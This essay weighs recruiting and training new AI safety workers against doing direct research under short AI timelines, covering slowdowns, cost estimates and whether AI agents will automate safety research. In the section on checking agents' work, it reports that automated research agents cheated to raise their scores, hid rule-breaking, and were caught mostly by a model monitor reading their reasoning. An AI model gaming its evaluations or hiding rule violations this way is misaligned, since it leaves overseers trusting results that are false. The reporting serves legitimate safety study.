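Funders probably have less leverage if AI arrives very soon, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in under two years. A decade would give them time to start organisations, pay for training and perhaps pay for AI systems to do safety research. Forethought concludes that work to prevent AI takeover has the most leverage if AI is 2–10 years away, with direct workers at the early end of that range and funders at the later end. It also concludes that work on improving a future without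 takeover has the most leverage if AI is more than ten years away, mainly because humanity is then more likely to avoid a takeover.

Nobody estimated how much risk a researcher could remove in each scenario, which weakens the argument. That amount could easily differ by a factor of three or ten, which would far outweigh a 30–50% difference in the value of the future. The early scenario has also come much closer. At the end of January 2026, a researcher had 23 months until the end of 2027. If she starts in January 2027, she has twelve, which is less than the two-year minimum in Forethought's range.

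An organiser can resemble either a direct worker or a funder. If she is an experienced researcher, she has the most leverage if AI arrives early, as long as she does research. Once she recruits beginners, she is in much the same position as a funder, because her effort needs time to turn into useful work. The conclusion about direct workers therefore gives her a reason to do research herself, but it doesn't give a first-year student a reason to prepare for AI arriving in 2027, since the student can't yet do that research.

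Another difficulty is that the growth Forethought counts in favour of later dates depends on people continuing to recruit. Forethought notes that the effective altruism community has historically grown by 10–25% a year and might continue to do so. At those rates, it would be two to six times larger at the end of 2035 than at the end of 2027. One researcher can leave recruiting to others, but if everyone with enough experience switched to direct work aimed at 2027, the larger field that makes 2035 look promising wouldn't exist.

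### Hedging and betting

The AI safety field might already be putting too much effort into preparing for early arrival. In his Forethought essay, Ord distinguishes hedging against early arrival, when the world would be least prepared, from betting on it. Hedging means putting somewhat more effort into early dates than their probability alone would justify. Ord wants governments, universities and civil society to hedge more, but he thinks specialists in AI risk already hedge strongly and may have begun to bet.

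A simple model gives a rough idea of how to divide effort between early and late arrival. Suppose that each doubling of the effort spent on a case adds the same benefit, and that this benefit is twice as large for early arrival as for late. The best plan then divides effort in proportion to each case's probability times this benefit. On Ord's figure of a 1 in 5 chance of arrival within five years, a third of the effort should go to early arrival. Giving it 80% would make sense only if the benefit were 16 times as large for early arrival as for late.

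Someone who sees an even chance of arrival within five years, and assumes the same twofold leverage, would put two-thirds of the effort into that period. A division of effort that looks reckless to Ord could therefore be an ordinary hedge to Kokotajlo. Ord argues that the field has gone too far, citing the many more appeals he sees for work aimed at very early dates than for work aimed at late ones. But appeals are a poor measure of how people spend their time, and people with urgent plans have more reason to write them.

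### What to do early and what to do late

Ord (2014) wrote *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* when transformative AI seemed much further away. He begins with a reason to wait, which he calls nearsightedness. The further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what would help. Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safer may find that the danger came from another kind, or that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway.

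He also gives four reasons to start some things early:

- **Course setting.** A change of direction does more good the sooner it happens.
- **Self-improvement.** A person who gets a degree early has more years in which to use it.
- **Growth.** People who join a movement can recruit others, at least until it has reached most of those who are naturally interested.
- **Serial depth.** Some research has many stages that people must complete in order, so adding more researchers at the end can't make up for a late start.

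Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, and that an hour of early movement building could produce a hundred hours of later work. He recommended more growth, self-improvement and course setting over the following decade, and more research on specific risks after that. He warned that very fast growth could change a movement's values or make it collapse.

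Ord's advice depended on having plenty of time. A survey of experts had given a median of 2040 for roughly human-level AI, which was then 26 years away. Ord's median for transformative AI, a somewhat different milestone, is now 2038. That is only two years earlier, but it is just 12 years away. Researchers can now study systems much more like the ones they fear, so by the paper's reasoning, direct work has become more valuable relative to recruitment.

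Dario Amodei makes a similar point about hindsight in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he compares studying the alignment of 2023's AI models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He heads a company that builds such models, so he has an interest in believing this, but the change he describes is real.

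Recruiting students still has an advantage from Ord's 2014 list, which is that they can specialise later, when it should be clearer which problems matter. A student who joins a group in 2027 can choose a speciality in 2030, while a researcher has to choose a problem now. For this reason, Ord counted advocates, money and influence among the resources least affected by nearsightedness, the difficulty of seeing in advance which work will matter. The advantage is largest for students who learn general skills and smallest for those who train from the start on the details of current models.

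One reader of the paper objected at the time that a movement needs real research to gather around, because people who only talk about doing research attract others who like to talk about it. Another argued that a person who starts while the field is small does a larger share of all the work, which matters most if AI arrives sooner than expected. Ord now accepts something close to the second objection, since he thinks the present shortage of people multiplies the value of direct work.

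In January 2026, Toby Tremlett drew attention to the paper again and asked whether the community should have put more into growth and less into research over the previous decade. One commenter was reluctant to second-guess what had been a marked success, but thought that the community still had too little talent and power for the problems it faced, and had several times drained resources from projects that were growing well. Another suspected that people with short timelines dominate the discussion. These are impressions, and nobody in the exchange tried to estimate what the extra recruits would have achieved or which research would not have been done.

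### Recruiting for a world that slows AI down

Some people who expect AI soon have a different reason to recruit students. They concede that recruiting a student helps less if AI arrives as soon as they expect. But companies or governments might slow its development, they argue, and a generation of young people who take the risks seriously would then have time to make a large difference. They think AI is likely to go badly, so they propose planning for the few scenarios in which it could still go well.

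The card player can ignore every other card because any of them would lose the game. The researcher could plan only for a slowdown in the same way if early AI meant certain disaster without one. But she believes her work could help even without a slowdown, so she has to weigh that case too. She also has to ask how likely a slowdown is and, since students take years to become useful, how long it would last.

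People discussed slowing AI far more seriously in 2026 than before, but they mostly discussed delays of weeks or months. OpenAI paused training on GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable model, for a little over two weeks before giving some customers access, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* asked for the means to slow development later, not for a pause now, as Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. One signatory, the policy writer Dean Ball, said he and most signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown to a pace still much faster than the present one. Senator Bernie Sanders went further and demanded that AI companies pause.

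Amodei asked for more time than most, writing in September that "an extra year or two" before AI models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time to work on alignment. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published at the end of November, Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build it first.

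Donald Trump has refused even this much. Two days after Amodei's September essay, he told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). Garekar (*Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, 2026) describes Congress as divided and inactive and thinks major legislation is unlikely before a serious incident. In November Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States would not allow anything to "control and stifle" AI (Hürriyet Daily News, *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'*, 2026). A day later he said that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on "some joint guardrails", but he gave no specifics (Los Angeles Times, *Trump says he'll penalize U.S. companies that build data centers*, 2026).

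His position may not last. The Los Angeles Times' *The AI backlash has arrived. Silicon Valley refuses to blink* (2026) reports that many Americans voted in November with data centres in mind, and that both Congress and state legislatures are working on rules for AI. Progress could also slow without a deliberate decision. The same article quotes an investment manager who considers AI companies expensive but doesn't expect a bubble to burst, and reports that investment in AI will probably cool in 2027. If investment cooled enough, students would gain time, as they would from a treaty.

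### How long a slowdown would have to last

Students who start in early 2027 will be ready in early 2032 if they need five years, or in early 2035 if they need eight. The table shows how many years a slowdown would have to add for each group to be ready just in time, and how many for each to have three years of useful work.

| Deadline without a slowdown | Five-year route: ready | Five-year route: three years of work | Eight-year route: ready | Eight-year route: three years of work |
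|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2028 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 10 |
| Early 2030 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| Early 2032 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Early 2035 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Amodei's extra year or two wouldn't be enough for either group if AI would otherwise arrive in early 2028. If it would otherwise arrive in early 2030, two extra years would give the faster group only enough time to start work. The extra time is most useful to students who were already close to being ready in time.

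The measures under discussion would probably slow AI progress less than Dario Amodei hopes. In November he proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days in which a company couldn't use a much more capable new model to improve its future models. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, such a rule would delay the Superhuman AI Researcher by about two months and AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. That assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous. Anthropic's trial of a 14-day waiting period would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks respectively if it continued throughout, and delaying one training run by six weeks would add two or three days. All of these estimates are very uncertain.

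Under an uncertain deadline, a short slowdown helps somewhat more than the table suggests. If the forecast has a median of two years and the same chance of arrival every year, a slowdown that moves every possible date back by two years doubles the expected work from a slow recruit. To match a year of her own work, the researcher would then need one recruit instead of two with a five-year lag, or 2.8 instead of 5.5 with an eight-year lag. A five-month delay would only reduce the 5.5 to about 4.8.

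On the same forecast, two extra years would still add much more working time for people who are already useful: two years for a working researcher, compared with about six months on average for a recruit who needs five years to become useful. An organiser who expects a slowdown of a year or two therefore has more reason to get nearly ready people into jobs than to start with beginners.

If AI is otherwise very near, the slow routes would be worthwhile only with a much longer slowdown. Lifland thinks that many years are needed to make the risk very small, and that this probably requires an agreement with China because the American lead is far too short. Suppose AI would otherwise arrive in early 2028, but there is a 10% chance of an agreement that delays it by ten years. A recruit with a five-year lag could then expect to do 0.6 years of useful work, and one with an eight-year lag 0.3 years.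 The researcher would need 1.7 or 3.3 recruits, respectively, from a year of organising, which is a high but not absurd target for a student group.

It is hard to judge how much extra effort would matter in those years. After a long slowdown, governments would probably have many more people working on the problem, so one more researcher would add less. But if Lifland is right that making superintelligence safe takes many years of research, somebody has to do that research while the agreement holds, and today's students would be among those available to do it.

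## Whether new people still matter once AI does the research

Students who finish their training during a long slowdown will help only if there is still useful research for them to do. If AI systems already do safety research better than people, a student could be ready years before transformative AI arrives and still have little to add.

### An earlier deadline for researchers

The guide for student organisers bases its deadline on when nearly all remote work will be automated, because AI systems would then do the safety research. Such research is mostly reading, writing code and running experiments on remote computers. New researchers will also be too late if people have lost control of the AI systems by then.

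Researchers might become obsolete well before most other remote workers. Reed (2026) points out in *The Goodhart Singularity* that AI companies have increasingly concentrated on coding and AI research. Safety experiments need many of the same skills. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reproduces in full, says the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Reed disputes the common inference that superintelligence in every domain would soon follow. If he is right, people who work on laws or public opinion could have years of useful work left after researchers have none.

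However, the usual milestones don't show exactly when researchers run out of useful work. For example, a company with what the AI Futures Project defines as an Automated Coder would rather give up its engineers than its AI, but it might still be much better off with both. An organiser needs to know how much one more person would add to a team that already has the AI. That contribution could stay above zero for some time after the milestone, and it would probably reach zero for beginners first.

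### A guess that half of newcomers will never catch up

One commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* guessed in 2026 that perhaps half of the people who start serious study or work in AI safety over the following year would "forever lag behind frontier AI systems in AI research ability". Even with further training, these people would learn more slowly than the systems improve.

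Nobody in the discussion offered data for or against the guess. Taken alone, it weakens the case for recruiting less than a nearer deadline would. With a median forecast of four years and a five-year lag, the researcher needed to add 0.4 recruits to match a year of her own work. If half of her recruits contribute nothing, she needs 0.8. Moving the median from four years to two would raise the number to 2.0. The guess matters more if the half who keep up would mostly have found the field without her, which seems likely because very able students have more ways into it.

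The commenter who credits very little of the field's impact to research questioned the guess even for research, replying that field-building attracts very able people who will already be using AI models to improve their own skills. This commenter also values building tools that help governments and companies coordinate.

A defender of the guess conceded that it applies much less to policy and communications, and that nobody needs five years of research to contribute. The defender still expected newcomers with little background in AI safety to struggle, because their job would soon be managing a group of AI agents, which another agent could do. The defender also expected them to find it harder to advance, because mentors and collaborators would gain nothing from working with them. The other side asked why that should stop anyone from advising policymakers or writing for the public.

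The point about mentors is the most worrying one for research training. A fellow usually gets a mentor's attention in exchange for doing some of the mentor's research. If an AI agent can do that research faster and more cheaply, the mentor's only remaining reasons to train the fellow are generosity and what the fellow might do years later.

### Agents with a score to improve

Anthropic has published two experiments that bear on whether agents can replace fellows in this way. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), agents looked for ways to train a strong AI model using only a weaker model's supervision. People will face a similar problem if they have to supervise AI that is smarter than they are. The agents outperformed human researchers, according to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Agents Surpass Humans in Alignment Research* (2026),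 an AI-generated summary, reports that they recovered 97% of the performance gap, meaning the strong model did almost as well as it would have if it had learned from correct answers. The agents also found ways to raise their score without solving the problem.

The later experiment, reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), was broader. It covered ten common faults in AI models, including deception, inventing facts, and agreeing with users who are wrong. Five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent would read the literature, propose a training method, use it on a small model for about half an hour, and receive a score. Then it would try again, drawing on what the other agents had found.

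The score measured how much of the gap between the original model and perfect behaviour a method closed. It combined three to five benchmarks, and a method had to improve on every one of them to score above zero. The agents made progress on all ten faults. Their top methods also worked on tests the agents had never seen, and their selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each devising methods for the same benchmarks. They submitted ideas for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so.

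However, the agents had large advantages. The people submitted their ideas once and never saw a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it was partly due to luck. On three of the seven faults, no human idea that preserved the model's general abilities scored above zero, but the scoring was strict, and an idea got a zero if even one benchmark didn't improve.

The best-known comparison also exaggerates the agents' advantage. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the human researchers closed 20%. But the human figure is an average over six people, and the agents' best method performed only 20% better than the best human proposal. Anthropic regards the result "less as a direct comparison" than as evidence that agents can find promising methods for people to refine.

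The difference in cost is harder to dismiss. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, while Chen and colleagues paid the researchers $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, excluding the cost of training the small models, compared with $1,200 for one person's eight hours. A research team could buy about 150 attempts by agents for less than one human proposal. A beginner who plans to spend a first year testing known methods on known benchmarks would therefore be competing with much cheaper agents.

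Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea, and these did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. But all the agents had read the same research literature, most of it presumably by people, so this doesn't show that human ideas are useless. The agents were improving on existing inventions. Of their methods for correcting a model's tendency to agree with users who are wrong, 98% were versions of one published technique.

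In another test, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of its usual safety training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet closed 65% of the gap between that version and perfect behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This test was closer to the work of safety teams at AI companies, but it covered only the same ten faults.

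### Agents without a score

Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse when it had to decide for itself what counted as success. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They gave an agent six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on AI models, and computing power for experiments. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

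The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the researchers rejected both papers, which scored 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents had proposed ideas much like the researchers' own, but tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as substantial findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent.

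The agents also handled criticism badly. AI reviewers rejected their drafts in dozens of rounds of revision and raised many of the objections the human authors later made. The agents added caveats but never fundamentally changed their approach.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading AI-written work. They may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. But Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software and saw nearly all the same failures, so one weak model or badly designed software is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

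More capable models have come out since, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them. A student who joins a group in 2027 and needs three years will compete with the AI of 2030. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic is about twice as fast as its historical rate, so it is risky to assume that agents will still have poor research judgement by then. But judgement may improve more slowly than engineering, because models are easier to train on tasks that a computer can grade.

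### Choosing, checking and being trusted

Even in the experiment where the agents did well, people chose the ten faults, the benchmarks, the rules and the general abilities that a method had to preserve. Anthropic acknowledges that accepted methods may have damaged abilities nobody measured, and that some faults are too rare or too new to have a benchmark. Somebody has to notice a new kind of fault before agents can work on it.

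People might also be needed to check the agents' work. Chen and colleagues excluded 2.4% of 1,601 records of agents' work because they contained cheating. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, some built training data that imitated the benchmark, and some hid that they had broken a rule. The monitor was another copy of Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic thinks it caught most of the cheating, because the model's written reasoning still tends to reveal what it is trying to do, but warns that this might not be true of future models. A person who spent an hour independently checking each record would need about 40 working weeks.

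Hiring more people to check the AIs' research may not be enough to catch its errors. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers what could go wrong even if the AIs doing the research don't sabotage it. Much of alignment research has no clear test of success, so the results could look convincing and still contain serious errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. A company would then be confident that its next model was safe when it wasn't. A beginner is unlikely to find mistakes that experienced researchers miss.

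Automation may therefore increase the demand for people who can judge research well while removing the work that teaches them to do it. Junior researchers usually learn by running experiments that senior colleagues chose, and AI agents can now do much of that work. If mentors stop assigning it to newcomers, they might take longer to become good enough to check the agents, even if AI explains the textbooks to them well. No study has tested this yet.

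Some research also has to be done before companies rely on automated researchers. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* favours efforts to slow AI down but still considers work on making those automated researchers safe extremely worthwhile. This work has to be done unusually early, so it suits people who could start within months and gives little reason to recruit a student who needs four years to prepare.

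Outside research, people may keep some jobs because others won't accept an AI doing them. A minister may want an adviser she can question, hold responsible and dismiss, even if an AI would give better advice. *The current bottleneck is political will* argues that governments' willingness to act is now scarcer than research. If so, automating research would leave the main obstacle in place, and people who can win officials' trust would still be valuable. The post still defends research as the way the field discovers dangers nobody had thought of.

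### Faster training against an earlier deadline

AI also helps newcomers learn. A student with little engineering experience can ask an agent to build and run an experiment that would once have taken months of preparation. In the NeurIPS experiment, AI reviewers found many of the faults that human experts later found, so a beginner could get some of a supervisor's criticism within minutes. Unlike the agents, the beginner might respond by changing the project. Chen Yueh-Han, who led the ten-fault study, was in the Anthropic Fellows Program when he helped build the automated researchers.

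Nobody seems to have measured how much sooner newcomers become useful with AI help. It probably shortens some parts of the pipeline far more than others. A model can explain a paper or correct code, but it can't shorten a degree with fixed requirements or give a student a reference that employers trust. Alumni of MATS valued their new contacts and their mentors' references as well as their new skills. A student who leaves every difficult decision to an AI agent may also learn less from each project.

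The table gives an invented example of how faster training and an earlier deadline could combine for people who start in early 2027. It assumes that AI help halves everyone's lag, which is generous for anyone taking a degree. It also assumes that automation ends useful human research in early 2030, two years before transformative AI arrives.

| Recruit | Lag without and with AI help | Years until deadline, without and with automation | Useful years, before and after both changes |
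|---|---|---|---|
| Doctoral student training as a research lead | 5, 2.5 | 5, 3 | 0, 0.5 |
| Undergraduate heading for research | 4, 2 | 5, 3 | 1, 1 |
| Engineer moving into safety research | 1, 0.5 | 5, 3 | 4, 2.5 |
| Policy adviser | 2, 1 | 5, 5 | 3, 4 |

The engineer loses the most, because faster training saves them little time. The undergraduate neither gains nor loses, and the doctoral student gains six months of useful work, though the engineer still contributes far more than either. The policy adviser benefits from faster training and loses nothing to automation.

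An earlier deadline reduces a recruit's expected work more when its date is uncertain. Suppose AI has the same chance of ending useful human research each year, and that automation cuts the median time until then from four years to two. If AI help also halves a recruit's training time, the recruit is as likely as before to be ready in time but can expect only half as many years of work. A recruit who needed four years of training would have to be ready immediately to keep the 2.9 years of expected work they had before. One who needed eight years would have to be ready in two to keep their own, smaller expectation.

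Each year of a recruit's work might achieve more, since a capable person could direct many AI agents. But AI also helps the researcher's own work in 2027. It raises her recruits' output relative to hers only if the better agents of later years help them more than the 2027 agents help her, and if those later agents don't make the recruits unnecessary first.

### Which roles are more exposed

No one has measured these two effects for different jobs, so any ranking is an inference from a few experiments and from the nature of the work.

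The earlier deadline probably matters more for people training to run experiments, build datasets or improve models on existing benchmarks. Agents already do this work cheaply, and the skills it requires are close to those that AI companies most want to automate. An engineer who can start this year may still do valuable work, but a student who will have the same skills in 2031 probably won't, unless AI progress slows a great deal.

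The balance is less clear for research leads and for people who check automated research. Agents are still poor at deciding which questions matter and whether the evidence answers them. People who already have that judgement could become more valuable as agents produce more work to assess. Someone who starts learning it now will need a long time, and agents might acquire it at about the same time. People from established fields such as computer security have already learned to look for hidden failures, so they may be able to start checking sooner than a student could.

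Faster training probably matters more for policy advisers, communicators and managers. They need to understand AI well enough to explain it or make decisions about it, and a model can teach them much of that while they keep using skills they already have. Their work also depends on relationships, which take time to form but which better AI doesn't automatically replace. The advantage is smaller for people who mainly write policy documents. With today's agents, the Georgia Tech students' three weeks of work on government consultations would probably take much less time, but officials could also receive many more responses and pay less attention to each.

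The guide for student organisers, written in early 2025, suggests steering technically skilled students towards governance if they can't contribute to technical safety research within three years. An organiser in 2027 who expects AI to do safety research better than people by the end of 2028 should set that limit closer to one year.

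## What a recruit is worth compared with direct work

Even a recruit who becomes useful within a year has taken up somebody's time. Whether that time was well spent depends on what the recruit adds to the field and what the recruiter would otherwise have done.

### The multiplier argument

In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Bergal imagines someone who could either spend a little time on direct work or use that time to get an equally talented friend into direct work for the rest of the friend's life. Recruiting the friend would almost double the person's lifetime contribution, because it adds a second career of direct work. Field-builders call this the multiplier effect.

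The doubling depends on a long career. Suppose the researcher spends a year recruiting a friend, who then needs another year to become useful. With twenty years until the deadline, they do 37 years of work between them, compared with the 20 she would have done alone. With three years until the deadline, she has two left and the friend has one, so together they do three years of work, the same as she would have done alone.

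Bergal says the argument rests on two premises, one about how good the recruiter's own direct work would have been and one about how easily the recruiter can get equally talented people to change careers. Most of her evidence is about the second. She says she has no rigorous way to compare direct work with field-building, so she offers her intuition on the first.

### Researchers who might do more as organisers

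Her intuition is that many of the people whom organisations such as Apollo, Redwood, METR and Anthropic's safety teams only just decide to hire could found or help to start a field-building organisation, and would do more good that way. This applies only to those who have the skills to start something, not to every researcher.

Buck Shlegeris told Bergal he doesn't know how many researchers have the skills for capacity-building, but that any who do should strongly consider it. He sees MATS and his own organisation, Redwood, as two approaches to getting more safety research done, and thinks MATS looks at least competitive with Redwood. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, agrees that the field undervalues capacity-building, but puts more emphasis on researchers doing some alongside their research. This avoids much of the trade-off because nobody gives up a whole year of research, and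 working researchers have more to teach.

Bergal chose whom to ask, and two of the four people she quotes are her colleagues at Coefficient Giving. Her own estimate has also changed. In 2021 she divided her time between grants for technical research and grants for capacity-building. She later gave up the technical research grants because she thought capacity-building had several times the impact, perhaps ten times. She now thinks technical research offers significantly better opportunities than it did then, so the gap has probably narrowed, although she still calls capacity-building "massively underrated".

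The best argument for her claim is that somebody else will usually take the research job. If the researcher turns down a post that attracts hundreds of applicants, the field loses only the difference between her and the next candidate. Field-building jobs are harder to fill. 80,000 Hours reports that one round of the IAPS policy fellowship drew thousands of applications, while only a few qualified people applied for a job helping to run it. Most participants in Kairos's Pathfinder Fellowship, which trains students to organise AI safety groups, have gone on to pursue research.

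But 80,000 Hours also says that the best candidate for an AI safety job is often significantly better than the second best. An outstanding researcher is therefore hard to replace, and the argument works best for a fairly good researcher who is unusually good at starting things or dealing with people. Nobody has measured how replaceable researchers are. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* assumes that 30% of a new researcher's contribution would not have happened without them, a number its writer describes as a judgement call. A forecaster has since pointed out two errors in the post's other inputs, and the post's writer now advises readers to use their own inputs.

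Moving from direct work into field-building also carries a personal risk because, according to 80,000 Hours, moving back is harder. One commenter on Bergal's post suggests that Coefficient Giving insure the people it would most like to see try. If their project failed and they couldn't find another decent job, they would receive $2,000 to $5,000 a month for up to five years. The commenter expects few to need the money for long.

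### What people say changed their careers

Bergal's evidence on the second premise comes largely from two surveys by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). For the first, in late 2020, it invited people whose careers its staff and advisers expected to do the most good. Most of the 217 respondents worked on the long-term future, which includes AI risk, or were interested in doing so.

Open Philanthropy asked respondents what had most increased the good they expected to do, relative to people of similar ability and background, such as siblings or classmates. Just under half of the answers clearly involved effective altruism and related communities. Other answers included medical school and "my mom".

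Eli Rose writes in *Introduction & Takeaways* that a few field-building projects could plausibly have had more than 100 times the impact of the others, but respondents' answers didn't show this. University groups were more uneven. The groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received 40–55% of all the credit that respondents gave to local and university groups, so a group at a less selective university may not do as well.

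The 2023 survey had 329 respondents, including staff at AI companies and safety organisations and some promising people early in their careers. Coefficient Giving asked each to list their four most important career influences, without suggesting any. Sixty per cent named a programme or organisation that its capacity-building team was funding. University groups appeared on 25% of the lists, 80,000 Hours on 20%, effective altruism conferences on 12% and the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of AI safety, on 11%. These answers mostly describe influences from 2020 to 2022, before AI risk was widely known.

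This is good evidence that people in the field remember these programmes as important, but it doesn't measure the programmes' counterfactual effect. Suppose 50 former members of a university group now work in AI safety, and all 50 name the group as an influence. If 40 of them would have entered the field anyway, the group added ten people. If it also put off 12 students who would otherwise have entered, it left the field two people smaller. The survey results would be the same in both cases, because those 12 students wouldn't be included. Rose acknowledges that the 2020 survey was "primarily data about success stories".

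The choice of respondents probably raised the 2023 figures further. Bergal says that Coefficient Giving found some of them through organisations that do capacity-building, and that they may have had projects it funds in mind because it was running the survey. In 2020, the funder could also see who had given each answer, which gave anyone hoping for a grant a reason to rate its other grants favourably.

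Survey estimates of influence can depend heavily on who asks and who answers. In a 2022 survey of its own users, 61% called 80,000 Hours the most influential resource for their careers. In Coefficient Giving's survey a year later, only 20% of respondents put it among their top four influences of any kind. The surveys asked different questions, but an organisation that surveys its own users will also hear mostly from people it has helped.

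Some of the people Bergal quotes say more precisely what would have happened otherwise. Julian Hazell, who makes AI policy grants at Coefficient Giving, thinks that he would probably have ended up in AI governance anyway, but that a grant and a fellowship made him useful much faster. His colleague Catherine Brewer guesses that friends at Oxford led her to take AI safety seriously about six months sooner, which led her to a summer fellowship.

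Getting people into the field sooner is worth more, relative to recruiting people who would never have joined, when transformative AI is near. If a student would have joined two years later without the group, the group adds two years to what could have been a thirty-year career. But if only three years remain before transformative AI, those two years are most of the useful work she will ever do, so sceptics who expect it soon can't dismiss a recruit just because she would have joined eventually.

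### Applicants who were turned away

Programmes could learn more by comparing the people they accept with similar people they reject. None of the 17 talent programmes examined in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* has published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group. Those that mention a counterfactual rely on participants' own estimates. Funders have spent at least $70 million on such programmes, and Kairos recently raised $50 million based on what it called a "shallow retrospective" of around 80 people. In fairness, most programmes are small and busy, and their staff have no training in evaluation.

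MATS could fairly easily follow the applicants it only just accepted and those it only just turned away, and compare how many in each group were doing useful work two years later. The two groups would have been about equally promising when they applied, so most of the difference between them would be due to the programme. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* has shown that one person can trace hundreds of alumni through LinkedIn, and its author is looking for collaborators to study counterfactual effects.

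The comparison would still have two flaws. Some rejected applicants would join another fellowship, which would make MATS look less useful than field-building as a whole is. Some accepted fellows would get jobs that rejected applicants would otherwise have taken, so the comparison would overstate how much MATS helps the field. The second problem gets worse as jobs become scarcer.

### Estimates of cost and of recruits per organiser

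*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, which presents models built for the Center for AI Safety in 2023, compares student programmes with paying researchers directly. It measures benefits in quality-adjusted research years, each equal to a year of work done now by a machine-learning scientist of average ability, at peak productivity, on a standard safety topic.

| Use of the money | Cost | Research years added | Research years per $1 million |
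|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-day programme for high-school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| One year of an exceptional scientist | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Five years of an exceptional doctoral student | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

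The scientist's single year counts as 84 because the model assumes the scientist is ten times as able as average and switches from irrelevant work to a topic ten times as relevant as the standard one. On these figures, $350,000 spent on the student group does about as much good as $300,000 spent on the scientist, but most of the inputs are quick guesses. The model compares uses of money, so it doesn't count the research that the group's organisers could have done themselves.

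Timing matters more than anything else in the model. Before adjustments for delay, changing productivity and people leaving AI, the student group produces 2,800 research years per $1 million, twenty times the final figure. One adjustment is a 20% discount for each year that research is delayed, on the grounds that early work in a small field has more influence. A year of research done five years from now therefore counts as about a third of a year done today. This discount is not mainly an allowance for the chance that transformative AI arrives first. Adding that chance, assuming a median arrival four years away and the same probability each year, would reduce the later year to 14% of a year done today.

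A higher discount rate lowers the value of some student programmes more than others. At very high rates the student group ranks first, and at very low rates it ties for last. Its members include doctoral students, who can start relevant research soon, while most people in the other programmes are years away from it. Without its doctoral students, the same group would look much worse to someone with short timelines.

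Sam Holton made a simpler estimate for AI Safety Camp, a research programme for newcomers. At $30,000 per new researcher and ten useful years each, the camp adds 333 research years per $1 million. Holton notes that the estimate depends heavily on timelines. If each researcher had only three useful years before transformative AI arrives, the figure would fall to 100.

The best-known estimate of recruits per organiser comes from BlueDot Impact. 80,000 Hours says that BlueDot has seven staff and has taught more than 7,000 people since 2021, nearly 1,000 of whom now have full-time AI safety jobs. If its courses made each of those people around 10% more likely to enter the field, BlueDot has added nearly 100 careers, but nobody measured the 10%. The figure of nearly 1,000 is also hard to reconcile with 80,000 Hours' estimate that just over a thousand people worked full-time in the whole field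 in 2025. Unless BlueDot's alumni make up most of the field, the two figures must cover different kinds of job.

Even if the estimate is far too high, BlueDot could still add more research than its staff would do directly. Seven people working for five years give 35 years of work. With a four-year median and a five-year lag, each of those years must add 0.4 recruits to match a year of research, which makes 14 recruits in total. BlueDot would reach 14 if it made its 1,000 successful alumni 1.4 percentage points more likely to enter the field. With a two-year median, it would need 70 recruits, or an increase of seven percentage points, and the result would be in real doubt. Both thresholds leave out the work of the people who teach BlueDot's courses and assume that its recruits are as able as its staff.

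### More applicants than places

A recruit who enters the field doesn't necessarily make it larger. Suppose three of the researcher's students get AI safety jobs. The first would have gotten one without her. The second beats another applicant who would have done the job 80% as well, and the third fills a post that would have stayed empty. She has added the equivalent of 1.2 workers.

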